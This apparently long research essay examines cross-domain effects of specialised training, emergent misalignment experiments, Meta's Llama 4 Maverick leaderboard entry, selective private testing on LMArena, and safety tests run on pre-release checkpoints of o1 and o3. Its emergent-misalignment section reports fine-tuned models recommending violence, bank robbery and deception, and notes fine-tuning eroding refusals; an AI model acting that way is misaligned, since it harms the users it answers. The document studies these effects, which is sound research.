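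Suppose a model has two weights and is trained equally on stories and code. If the gradient for stories is (1, 0) and the gradient for code is (2, 1), the bracket is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, so training on code also improves the stories. If the gradient for code is (−2, 1), the bracket is 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, so the stories get worse even though half the training is on them.

Su and colleagues tested this on reward models, which judge other models' answers. They trained models with about 7 billion weights to choose the better of two answers in mathematics, code and safety. The table gives one model's accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark as the researchers added domains to a single training run.

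| Training data | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| Mathematics | 68.9 | 96.4 | 91.6 |
| Mathematics and code | 68.0 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.2 | 92.6 | 93.8 |

Training on mathematics made the model almost five points better at judging code but three points worse at judging safety. Each new domain then reduced the gain in mathematics. Three separate specialists, each tested in its own domain, averaged 91.7%, compared with 89.5% for the model trained on all the domains together. The gap was wider on JudgeBench, a different benchmark, at 75.4% to 69.0%. Combining the specialists through on-policy distillation produced a model that scored 91.6% on the domain tests and 73.1% on JudgeBench, recovering most of what mixed training had lost.

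Developers may be able to fix some of this interference without separate specialists. During distillation, mathematics answers were long, so they made up 63% of the text the student model wrote and dominated its updates. Balancing the three domains' shares improved accuracy by 3.4 points in code and 2.5 in safety, with almost no loss in mathematics. Fiction also tends to be long, so a developer that added it to a general training run might need a similar correction.

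The distilled model did better than mixed training on one creative writing task and worse on another. It scored 52.3% at picking the best of several pieces, 5.3 points higher than mixed training, but 64.96% at choosing between two pieces, compared with 67.72% for mixed training. None of the specialists had trained on writing, so these scores measure side effects of training on other subjects. They also measure how well a model judges prose, and a model that judges prose well may still write it badly. The scores are therefore not good evidence for or against making a separate writing model.

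*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its first reasoning models, gives much more encouraging results for training on one domain. Mistral used reinforcement learning to train one copy of a model with 24 billion weights on mathematics alone and another on code alone.

| Training | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 32.2 | 22.7 |
| Mathematics only | 62.5 | 38.3 |
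| Code only | 49.7 | 42.7 |

Training on mathematics improved programming performance 78% as much as training on programming did. Mistral also tested a larger model before and after reinforcement learning on both subjects, and its scores for following instructions and using software tools rose slightly. The company model described in the previous section got worse at following instructions after mixed training, but Mistral's larger model didn't, so this kind of damage isn't inevitable.

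*Magistral* and *RM-OPD* conflict less than they first seem to, because mathematics training helped with code in both. Mathematics and code reward similar habits, such as working step by step and checking the result. Judging whether a request is dangerous requires different habits. Writing convincing fiction probably does too, but this is only a guess, because neither study measured the quality of models' prose.

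The closest evidence in a general model is the fall in Xiaomi's creative writing score, but Xiaomi changed several things at once, so nobody can attribute the fall to code or any other subject. A proper test would train two copies of one checkpoint for the same length of time, give only one of them extra code, and ask readers to compare their stories without knowing which model wrote which. Until someone does this, the cause of GPT-5.2's weaker prose will also be unclear.

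### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour in areas unrelated to the training data. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the model then began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, it told users to electrocute themselves and suggested violence as a way to make quick money.

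The headline rate was about 20% of answers, but it came from eight questions that Betley's team selected because the results were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that in the original experiment's controls, the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when similar insecure code came with an educational purpose. The model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the answers as well as from their content.

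Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) confirmed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the problem extended beyond code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Every set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of good advice did not. A model trained on wrong answers about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones, which is a problem for developers who rely on people to spot bad training data.

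Wang and colleagues traced much of the effect to a pattern of internal activity they called a toxic persona. Strengthening the pattern made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. On this account, GPT-4o had already learned about villains from its original training text, and the bad advice made it more likely to act like one. Training on about 200 harmless examples reversed the effect of the insecure code.

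#### How well the finding has held up

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code by having both complete 240 unfinished sentences. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A DeepSeek model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun.

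GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open models did so consistently. Both had more than 200 billion weights, and the effect was generally stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67. Misalignment also appeared late in training. At the last checkpoint before it appeared, the affected models had learned an average of 93% of the task, so a developer could often avoid the problem by stopping early. Training on reckless medical advice affected all 12 models, and stopping early helped only by leaving much of the task unlearned. However, advice that endangers patients is close to what the test measures, so this is weaker evidence of behaviour spreading to unrelated subjects.

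Domingues and colleagues tested eight newer or smaller open models on 13 training sets and found no clear relationship with size. They scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. For each one they calculated

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is how often the original model showed the behaviour and r′ is how often the fine-tuned version did. If fine-tuning increased deceptive answers from 50% to 70%, Δ would be 0.4, because the model had moved 40% of the way to being deceptive every time.

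The average Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, had the second-highest average at 0.306. None of the eight models had close to 200 billion weights, so these results don't rule out the threshold that Schreiber and Goldstein suggest, but they show that a fairly small model can be badly affected. Copies trained on harmless answers to the same prompts barely changed.

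The two newest models were the least affected, which may mean that developers have become better at preventing the problem. Qwen3.8 may also have been less affected because the researchers trained a small set of added weights, which changed the attention mechanism in only 16 of the model's 64 layers due to its unusual design. Ministral's score should also be treated with caution, since the model lost almost seven points on general ability tests and some of its bad answers may have been simple mistakes.

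*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts more doubt on the phenomenon. Its experiments produced misalignment, but the result was highly sensitive to minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to correct the models almost at once, but the researchers found that this effect depended largely on the length of the answers. This is a reason for caution about the quick recovery that Wang and colleagues reported, although the two teams used different models and data.

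Experiments on small open models are an uncertain guide to the risk for a commercial flagship model. They will understate the risk if the effect grows with model size, while experiments on GPT-4o will overstate it if newer models resist the effect.

### What this implies for a fiction model

One worry about training a model on novels, where characters often lie, threaten and kill, is that the model will behave the same way. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They searched a million web pages for text that activated a model's internal patterns associated with misalignment. Many of the pages they found were about villainous characters, domination and manipulation, including descriptions of fictional characters on fan sites.

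The researchers then fine-tuned three open models, with 8 to 27 billion weights, on up to 1,000 of the worst pages, which they had cleaned up and paired with suitable prompts. No run produced more than 4.6% misaligned answers, and in the run that reached this figure, about a third of the answers were incoherent. By comparison, training on deliberately bad advice had misaligned 17% to 35% of answers.

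The outcome changed when GPT-4o mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Training on this material made up to 10.8% of the model's answers misaligned, while nearly all of its answers stayed coherent. Questions and answers inspired by random web pages had a weaker effect, so the dark subject matter contributed, but apparently only in a form that the model could learn as its own way of answering users. Wang and colleagues had also found that human-written data caused broad misalignment only in special cases, such as when the original model was already slightly misaligned.

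A fiction model trained on published novels therefore seems unlikely to become broadly malicious. The educational control in Betley's experiment supports this, since a story, like the educational setting, gives the model an innocent reason for producing bad behaviour. A roleplay model deserves more caution. MiniMax trained M2-her partly on artificial dialogue, which is closer to the form of text that led to misalignment in Vetter and colleagues' experiment. Vetter's group also found that misaligned models had stronger internal patterns for roleplay and weaker ones for refusing requests and for being an assistant. Roleplay training might plausibly cause some of the same changes, because it is meant to make the model stop sounding like an assistant. Unlike Vetter's pages, however, MiniMax's dialogues were not chosen for their harmfulness, and none of this is evidence that M2-her behaves badly.

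A more ordinary danger is that the fiction model will refuse less. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier research in which fine-tuning on innocuous general-purpose data partly undid a model's safety training. In one of those studies, examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats weakened safety the most. Stories could still weaken safety, even though they contain few of these, and developers can't easily identify the harmful examples by reading them. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) used the changes each example made to a model's weights to find data that might weaken safety. The examples it flagged included failed attempts to use software tools, arithmetic word problems and plain coding tasks.

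### Whether the parent's test results still apply

The experiments give a developer some reason to apply a parent model's test results to a specialised version, but less than it might expect. OpenAI's argument for doing this with GPT-Rosalind-5.5 relied on the biology data being unrelated to AI research. But Mistral's code-only training raised its model's mathematics score by 17.5 points, so training on one subject can substantially improve performance in another that doesn't appear in the data. Mistral was teaching a model to reason at length for the first time, however, and GPT-5.5 had far less to gain from a little more training. The writing specialists' small loss of general knowledge is probably a better guide to the effects of fine-tuning a finished model on prose.

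It is much less safe to assume that a specialised model will behave like its parent. A fiction model could keep its parent's scores in mathematics and biology while becoming more willing to flatter a lonely user or to explain how a character's bomb works. Even a safety test might miss this if it produced only a single score. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical scores on the eight original questions about misalignment. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of eight behaviours, and the biggest difference was usually in deception.

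## Leaderboard entries that differed from the released model

A specialised version can cause confusion even if nobody sells it. In April 2025 Meta promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model with a leaderboard score from a version that customers couldn't download. This closely resembles the Halden example, in which the company enters checkpoint C on a leaderboard and sells checkpoint A.

### How the leaderboard turns votes into scores

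LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It doesn't simply count wins, because a win over a strong model means more than a win over a weak one. Instead, it fits a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes. If π is a model's strength, the probability that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

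The published scores, s, work like chess ratings, so every 400 points multiplies a model's strength by ten:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((sⱼ − sᵢ)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, and one with a 17-point lead about 52%.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measured which traits went with winning. They had an AI model pick the answer in each pair that showed a trait more, then compared its choices with the voters':

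strength = κ × relevance

κ measures agreement beyond chance, and relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer clearly showed more of the trait. Suppose one answer is clearly longer in 80% of pairs, and the longer one wins 60% of those. Chance would give 50%, so κ is (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2, and the strength is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16.

They found the same figure for longer answers on the Arena. Structured formatting scored 0.17, factual correctness 0.11 and conciseness −0.09. These are weak associations, and a longer answer may win because it contains more useful information. Still, a developer who wanted more votes could reasonably start by adding headings and making answers longer.

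### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Maverick, a general model with 400 billion weights, on 5 April 2025. The opening summary of Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) mentioned an "experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". (Elo is a rating system from chess.) The score put Maverick second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Fine print in Meta's materials described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality".

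A careful reader could therefore have learned on the first day that a separate version existed. Meta didn't explain in the announcement how it had made that version or say that readers couldn't download it. Meta also cited the score as evidence that Maverick performed well for its cost, although customers couldn't buy the version that earned the score.

Users soon noticed that the model behaved very differently on the Arena than elsewhere, even with Meta's recommended system prompt. *Llama 4* (2025), in the newsletter Interconnects, called the Arena version's character "juvenile" and described the released model as smart, with a reasonable tone. The developer Simon Willison told The Verge that the model's second-place ranking had really impressed him and that he was annoyed with himself for not reading the small print.

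Meta's spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was optimised for chat and "also performs well on LMArena". The "also" implies that Meta made it for another purpose, but Gabriel didn't name one.

In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was "a customized model" designed to appeal to voters. LMArena promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard and tighten its rules, and it published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's head-to-head comparisons.

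#### What the comparisons showed

The experimental version consistently gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025). *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* (Digital Watch) described the public version as more concise.

The Arena already had a way to adjust for some of this. Its operators, writing as LMSYS (2024), had added three measures of style to the regression that produces the scores. In simplified form:

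log-odds(i beats j) = βᵢ − βⱼ + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × headers + γ₃ × lists

Each β is a model's strength after the adjustment. Each style term is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and its γ measures how much voters favour that feature. If people vote for headers whichever model writes them, γ₂ accounts for those votes instead of the model's β.

With this adjustment, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, so length, headers and lists explain some of its success but probably not most of it. The rest could come from better answers, or from emoticons and a chatty tone, which the regression didn't adjust for.

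The Decoder reported on 12 April that the downloadable model ranked 32nd. Its score of about 1273 was 144 points below the experimental version's. By the formula above, that gap means the experimental version should beat the downloadable one in about 70% of votes.

The fall of 30 places looks worse than it was, because many models had nearly the same score. The Decoder also pointed out that an older Qwen model ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is a reason to doubt the ranking as a guide to general ability. The released Maverick did better on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI than with Arena voters, ranking 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time (Epoch AI, *Llama 4 Maverick*).

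#### Whether it was a separate checkpoint

A system prompt can make a model chattier, so the style of the answers doesn't prove that the experimental version had different weights from the released model. Meta's phrase "chat optimized version" and LMArena's "customized model" both suggest extra training, but neither confirms that the weights differed.

Stronger evidence came from Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist. He told the Financial Times that the team had "fudged" the results slightly by using different models for different benchmarks, as Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* reported in January 2026. This suggests that the problem went beyond the Arena, although he doesn't name the other benchmarks in the quoted remarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he had almost no involvement in Meta's language models after the first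 Llama, so he was probably relaying what colleagues had told him.

Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a more serious rumour, that Meta had trained the models on benchmark test sets. He blamed the uneven quality users saw on companies still setting up the new models. He may have been partly right about other tests. The testing company Artificial Analysis raised Scout's score from 36 to 43 after it began accepting answers in another format, though Maverick, the larger model, gained only one point. But faulty setups can't explain the gap on the Arena, where Meta had acknowledged entering a different version.

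#### What the score meant for writers

Meta's announcement also recommended Maverick for creative writing. A novelist who trusted that recommendation because of the Arena score would have downloaded a model with a different style from the one that earned the score.

Even if a leaderboard entry had matched the released model, its score would have been a poor guide to how well the model wrote long fiction. *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that the Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 English words. Arena users also favored particular topics. A released sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

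Fiction.live, a site for interactive stories, tests whether models can follow a long narrative, including what each character knows. At 120,000 tokens, the released Maverick answered 28.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two models had been listed next to each other on the Arena leaderboard, but the Maverick entry there was a different version from the one released.

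### Testing many versions in private

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* reported how many unreleased versions some developers had tested on the Arena under code names, with the option of publishing only the best result. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the Arena.

Their data covered two million votes on 243 public models from 42 developers, between January 2024 and April 2025. The count of private versions rests on a much smaller sample of about 5,800 votes, which they scraped from January to March 2025, recording the models' responses about their own identity. They found 27 private versions from Meta, all in March, and ten from Google. Another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43. (The abstract of the version for the NeurIPS conference attributes the 27 to "one provider" without naming Meta.)

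The researchers didn't have the scores of Meta's 27 private versions. It isn't clear how many of them were versions of Maverick, or whether the one that scored 1417 was the best of them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena denied favouring any developer. It said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for. It also said it had tested nine versions for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had reported finding no private versions from academic laboratories and suggested that only some developers knew about the option. Both accounts could be true, since some small laboratories may not have read the published policy.

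LMArena also said it had always published results only for publicly available models. That is hard to reconcile with the Maverick entry, which scored 1417 points but was not the model Meta had released.

### How much a developer gains from picking the best score

Suppose a developer enters N equally good versions, each with a true score of μ. Each gets a limited number of votes, so its measured score is μ plus a random error with standard deviation σ. The developer publishes the highest measured score.

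If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that one version's error is below z standard deviations is Φ(z). The highest error is below z only if all N are, and the chance of that is Φ(z) multiplied by itself N times. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the highest error, and averaging over it gives the expected gain:

E[best score] − μ = σ × ∫ z N φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

where φ is the density of the bell curve. The integral depends only on N. It is about 1.54 for ten versions and 2.0 for 27.

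If a model wins about half of its n votes, σ is roughly 347/√n rating points, ignoring ties. This is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and six after 3,000.

The researchers showed this noise by entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 11. LMArena replied that the margins overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. This is correct, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from the noise.

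LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a σ of about 5. This table gives the expected gain, in rating points, for both values of σ.

| Equally good versions entered | Gain in units of σ | Gain if σ = 5 | Gain if σ = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 25 |

These gains are large enough to move a model up a few places in a crowded part of the ranking, but far too small to explain the 144-point gap between the two versions of Maverick. For luck alone to produce that gap from 27 versions, σ would have to be 72, which is about its value with two dozen votes. LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. With that many votes, luck could add at most about 16 points, so the rest of the gap must come from real differences between the two versions.

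#### The dispute over the size of the effect

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives much higher but inconsistent estimates. It reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. By the formula above, the first gain would require a σ of 65 and the second a σ of 27.

LMArena objected that the researchers had drawn scores from a bell curve whose arbitrary width determined the result. The technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* describes a simulation of identical entries in which the effect was about a tenth as large as in the study.

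The critics have the better of this argument if the versions are identical. But developers don't usually enter 27 copies of one checkpoint, and the study's theoretical argument allows the versions to differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of τ, the best measured score will be above the average true score by about

(the value for N) × √(τ² + σ²)

and on average a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of that lead will be real. Take 27 versions with a τ of 20 and a σ of 11. The winner will appear to be about 46 points better than the average version. About 35 of those points are a real difference between the versions, and 11 are luck.

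The researchers also entered two different candidates for a larger Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, so choosing the higher-scoring candidate could have given Cohere a model that performed better on Arena, as well as a score raised by luck.

New votes gradually reduce the bias caused by luck. LMArena said the bias "quickly goes to zero" as they arrive, but this slightly overstates the speed if the old votes still count. If a model has a ten-point bias after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 will reduce it to about five. The bias is greatest when the model first appears, which is when developers and journalists are most likely to quote the score. LMArena planned to label these early scores provisional if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once.

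### When voters' preferences are a real improvement

LMArena argued that only a better model could substantially raise a score. According to The Decoder, it also said that if private testing helped developers satisfy millions of people, "that's a positive thing". This is a reasonable view for a chat product. Voters are entitled to prefer friendly, neatly arranged answers, and a developer who learns of this preference from the Arena can make a product they enjoy more.

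A model can get better at winning votes without getting better at much else. *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes an experiment that fine-tuned three copies of a small Cohere model with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. The table gives each copy's win rate against a Llama model and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

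| Share of training data from the Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The first copy's win rate corresponds to a rating about 205 points below the Llama model's, while the third copy was almost level with it. Tuning could therefore plausibly produce a gap as large as Maverick's, though Meta had presumably already trained the released Maverick on plenty of conversation, leaving less to gain. LMArena objected that an AI model, not human voters, had judged these answers, and that the result didn't show what would happen on the live site. That is a fair objection to the exact figures, but it does little to challenge the contrast between the two tests, since general knowledge didn't improve at all.

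Private testing also gives a developer more data to tune with. When Cohere increased its private entries from one to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

LMArena's defence is strongest when the developer releases the version that people voted for. Users then get the style that won, including any real improvement, and only the part of the score that came from luck is misleading. Meta released a different version, so people who downloaded Maverick got a model with neither that style nor that score. Users of Meta's own apps may have got the version that people voted for. The announcement invited people to try Llama 4 in WhatsApp and Instagram but didn't specify the version.

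Willison thought LMArena's first response to the study missed the most interesting point. If companies can enter dozens of versions and quietly withdraw all but the best, they have a strong incentive to train for the leaderboard. The public also never sees the withdrawn versions' scores, which would help people judge how well a company is doing.

### Other entries, before and since

Testing under a code name was already common. In April 2024 an undocumented model called gpt2-chatbot appeared on the Arena, and people worked out that it was OpenAI's when an error message exposed details of the company's systems. In November 2024 two experimental Gemini models reached first place within a week of each other. Google had made both available to outside developers, so they could use the same models that were ranked.

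OpenAI's March 2025 entry, an updated `chatgpt-4o-latest`, was closer to Maverick. It took second place, and Willison noted that it was the model used in ChatGPT and that OpenAI sold it to developers separately from the ordinary GPT-4o, at a higher price. OpenAI said it would bring the improvements to a dated GPT-4o model in the following weeks. Until then, a business that bought the cheaper GPT-4o because of the ranking would have got a different model. However, the entry was correctly named, and customers could buy the exact model that voters had tested.

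LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models. Most of the tests were presumably routine, and no later mismatch as clear as Maverick's seems to have become public, on the Arena or on a writing leaderboard. Outsiders would have difficulty finding a mismatch that the developer didn't mention, since they learned of Maverick's from Meta's own fine print.

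Luck would distort a writing leaderboard more easily than a general one, because fewer people vote on stories. With 300 votes for each version, σ would be about 20 points, and a developer who entered ten equally good versions could expect to gain 31 points. A version tuned for fiction could also win on merit, as the fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o did with expert readers. The result would still mislead novelists if the developer entered that version under the general model's name and then sold them the general model.

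## Safety and capability tests run on earlier checkpoints

Meta chose to enter a separate version of Maverick on the leaderboard, but a developer can also test one checkpoint and release another without planning to, because careful tests take weeks and training continues in the meantime. Safety tests on a version weaker than the product will be too reassuring, and capability tests on a stronger version will lead customers to expect too much. OpenAI's tests probably understated the abilities of the released o1, while its early scores overstated those of the released o3.

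### How the versions drift apart

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, spent 15 days testing checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini before their release, according to the models' system card (OpenAI, 2025). Models usually become more capable during training, so results from an early checkpoint tend to understate the released model's abilities. Changes in behaviour are harder to predict, since the last weeks of training might make a model refuse dangerous requests more often or make it too agreeable.

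Jailbreak results are more likely to be too optimistic. Before o1-preview came out in September 2024, human testers wrote most of their jailbreaks against earlier versions, and OpenAI then reran them on a later one. If the later version had learned to resist those particular jailbreaks, it would have looked safer against new attacks than it was.

Developers often leave formatting, tone and instruction-following until late in training, as Cohere did with style. These can affect test scores. On GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question, guessing would score 25%, but Epoch AI recorded 15% for one small Mistral model because the model often failed to give its answer in the required form. A model that operates software has many more ways to lose marks like this, so tests run before this late training can miss abilities the model already has.

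Reasoning budgets usually bias results in the other direction, because a developer can let a model think for much longer in a demonstration than it can afford to for every subscriber. The demonstration then overstates what customers will get, though it may be a fair guide to what a determined user could achieve by running the product many times.

Developers test for dangerous skills on "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual refusals, because a model that refuses would score low even on questions it could otherwise answer. OpenAI asked o3 and o4-mini long questions about creating a biological threat. The helpful-only versions scored above 20% at every stage of the process, while the versions it planned to launch refused all the operational planning steps. Helpful-only results overstate what an ordinary customer can get, but they are a better estimate of what someone could get by defeating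 the safeguards.

Updates after release can improve or worsen a model's test results. In April 2025, OpenAI published new scores for the latest version of o1 next to those for o3. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o1's accuracy had fallen from 55% to 47% since December, and its hallucination rate had fallen from 20% to 16%. Its score for refusing difficult harmful requests was still 92%. OpenAI had warned that scores for live models "may vary slightly" from those at launch, but the eight-point drop in accuracy was more than slight. Noise or changes to the test may explain some of the difference on PersonQA.

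### The dispute over o1's system card

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024. In the system card, OpenAI (2024) described the model used for the Preparedness tests as "a near-final, post-mitigation model", meaning that it had received the safety training needed for launch. OpenAI labelled the results "o1" but noted that the production model's exact scores might vary.

Some of those results were strangely poor. The table shows the percentage of hacking challenges that each model solved within 12 attempts, with o3's results from the following April for comparison.

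| Level of challenge | o1-preview | o1, near-final | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 50 | 46 | 89 |
| University | 25 | 13 | 68 |
| Professional | 16 | 13 | 59 |

OpenAI put the gap between o1-preview and o1 down largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions.

The analyst Dylan Patel publicly asked what OpenAI had done to make o1 worse. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company hadn't run some of the benchmarks on the release version, which should be better than the tested checkpoint. Roon wasn't entirely sure why OpenAI hadn't said this more clearly. Roon added that the Preparedness tests were meant to certify that models aren't dangerous, not to showcase their abilities, and that rapid progress meant OpenAI had to write more of the cards that report these tests.

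The blog post *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, which reproduces the exchange, objects that this defence makes the safety problem worse. Customers may be pleased that the released model is better than the tested one, but a test meant to rule out dangerous abilities is less convincing if it used a weaker model. The post also criticises the card for omitting o1 pro, the version that used more computing power. Its author asked OpenAI on 11 December which results applied to the released models and had received no substantive answer by the afternoon of 13 December.

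OpenAI evidently expanded the card's explanation later. A copy of the longer text, *Scope of testing*, lists two checkpoints, `o1-near-final-checkpoint` and `o1-dec5-release`. OpenAI used the near-final checkpoint for the Preparedness tests and outside red teaming (attempts by experts to make the model misbehave). It used the release version for its own safety tests, including tests of refusals and hallucinations, and for tests of the model's reasoning and performance in different languages.

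OpenAI described the changes between the two checkpoints as "incremental post-training improvements", mainly in following formats and instructions. Both checkpoints had the same base model, and OpenAI judged that its earlier frontier testing still applied.

This list answers part of the criticism. The blog post's title goes too far because it rests on the assumption that the refusal and jailbreak scores also came from an earlier checkpoint. But the list strengthens the objection to the hacking results. OpenAI had blamed o1's low scores partly on poor instruction-following, which it then improved before release, so the near-final checkpoint's scores probably understate the released model's hacking ability. The list also gives only one checkpoint for each group of tests, so readers can't compare the two checkpoints on the same tests.

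The mismatch probably didn't change OpenAI's decision to release o1. OpenAI had rated o1-preview Low for cybersecurity, so o1 could have matched its results and kept the same rating. A much better result might have raised o1 to Medium, which still allowed release under the rules at the time. Only a High rating would have prevented release, and o3 didn't reach High even with far better scores, although OpenAI had revised its framework by then. OpenAI had a reasonable case for releasing o1, but it hadn't given readers enough information to judge that case.

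METR's results suggest that the scaffold (the software that lets a model act as an agent) was a problem as well as the choice of checkpoint. The blog post assumed that METR had tested the final model, but according to OpenAI, METR had an earlier checkpoint. With a simple scaffold, o1 seemed worse than a publicly available model. METR then adapted the scaffold, for example by having o1 choose among six options at each step, and the same model performed about as well as people who had two hours for each task.

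Even then, METR thought that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, many due to incorrect tool use. OpenAI could have retested the release version with a poor scaffold and still underestimated its capabilities.

o1-preview was also affected. In a note about its persuasion tests, OpenAI said its new results for o1-preview came from the final checkpoint, whereas the earlier card had used a near-final one.

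### What changed between the o3 preview and the release

OpenAI previewed o3 in December 2024 with strong scores on two difficult benchmarks. The version it released on 16 April 2025 scored much lower on both. The two versions had different weights and different amounts of computing power available, and the questions on one of the benchmarks had also changed.

#### ARC-AGI

The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to test how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. This table combines the preview results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) with the release results in its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). Each score is for 100 puzzles that the foundation has not published.

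| Version of o3 | Computing setting | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 87.5% |
| Preview | 6 attempts per puzzle | 75.7% |
| Release | Medium reasoning | 53% |
| Release | Low reasoning | 41% |

The preview's two scores came from the same model, so the 12-point gain between them reflects only the use of about 172 times as much computing power. The token counts work out at about 56,000 per attempt in both settings, so the extra computing power went into more attempts, not longer ones. At later prices, ARC Prize put the cost per puzzle at $26 for six attempts and $4,560 for 1,024. The release also gained 12 points from low to medium reasoning.

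The gap of about 23 points between the preview's lower score and the release's medium score is harder to explain. At medium reasoning, seven of the 100 puzzles had no result, and ARC Prize counted them as wrong. If o3 had solved all seven, it would have scored 60%, so missing answers can't account for most of the gap.

The remaining difference could come from the weights, the computing power or both. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, and that it wasn't offered with as much computing power as the preview had used. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, but hadn't trained the release on them directly. To separate these effects, someone would have to run the release with the preview's computing power, or test a version of the preview that hadn't been trained on the puzzles. In December,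 ARC Prize noted that it hadn't yet tested such a version.

At its high reasoning setting, the release returned results for only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize warned against treating the 82% as a score, because easier puzzles tended to finish first.

#### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI claimed in December that o3 had solved more than 25% of them, but the released model scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Gülen (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had qualified the 25% figure by saying that it required "aggressive test-time compute settings".

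The benchmark had also grown. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch AI as saying that OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The added problems can't explain the whole gap if the larger set includes all the earlier ones. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers, and even if all 29 were among the original 180, o3 would have scored only 16% on that set.

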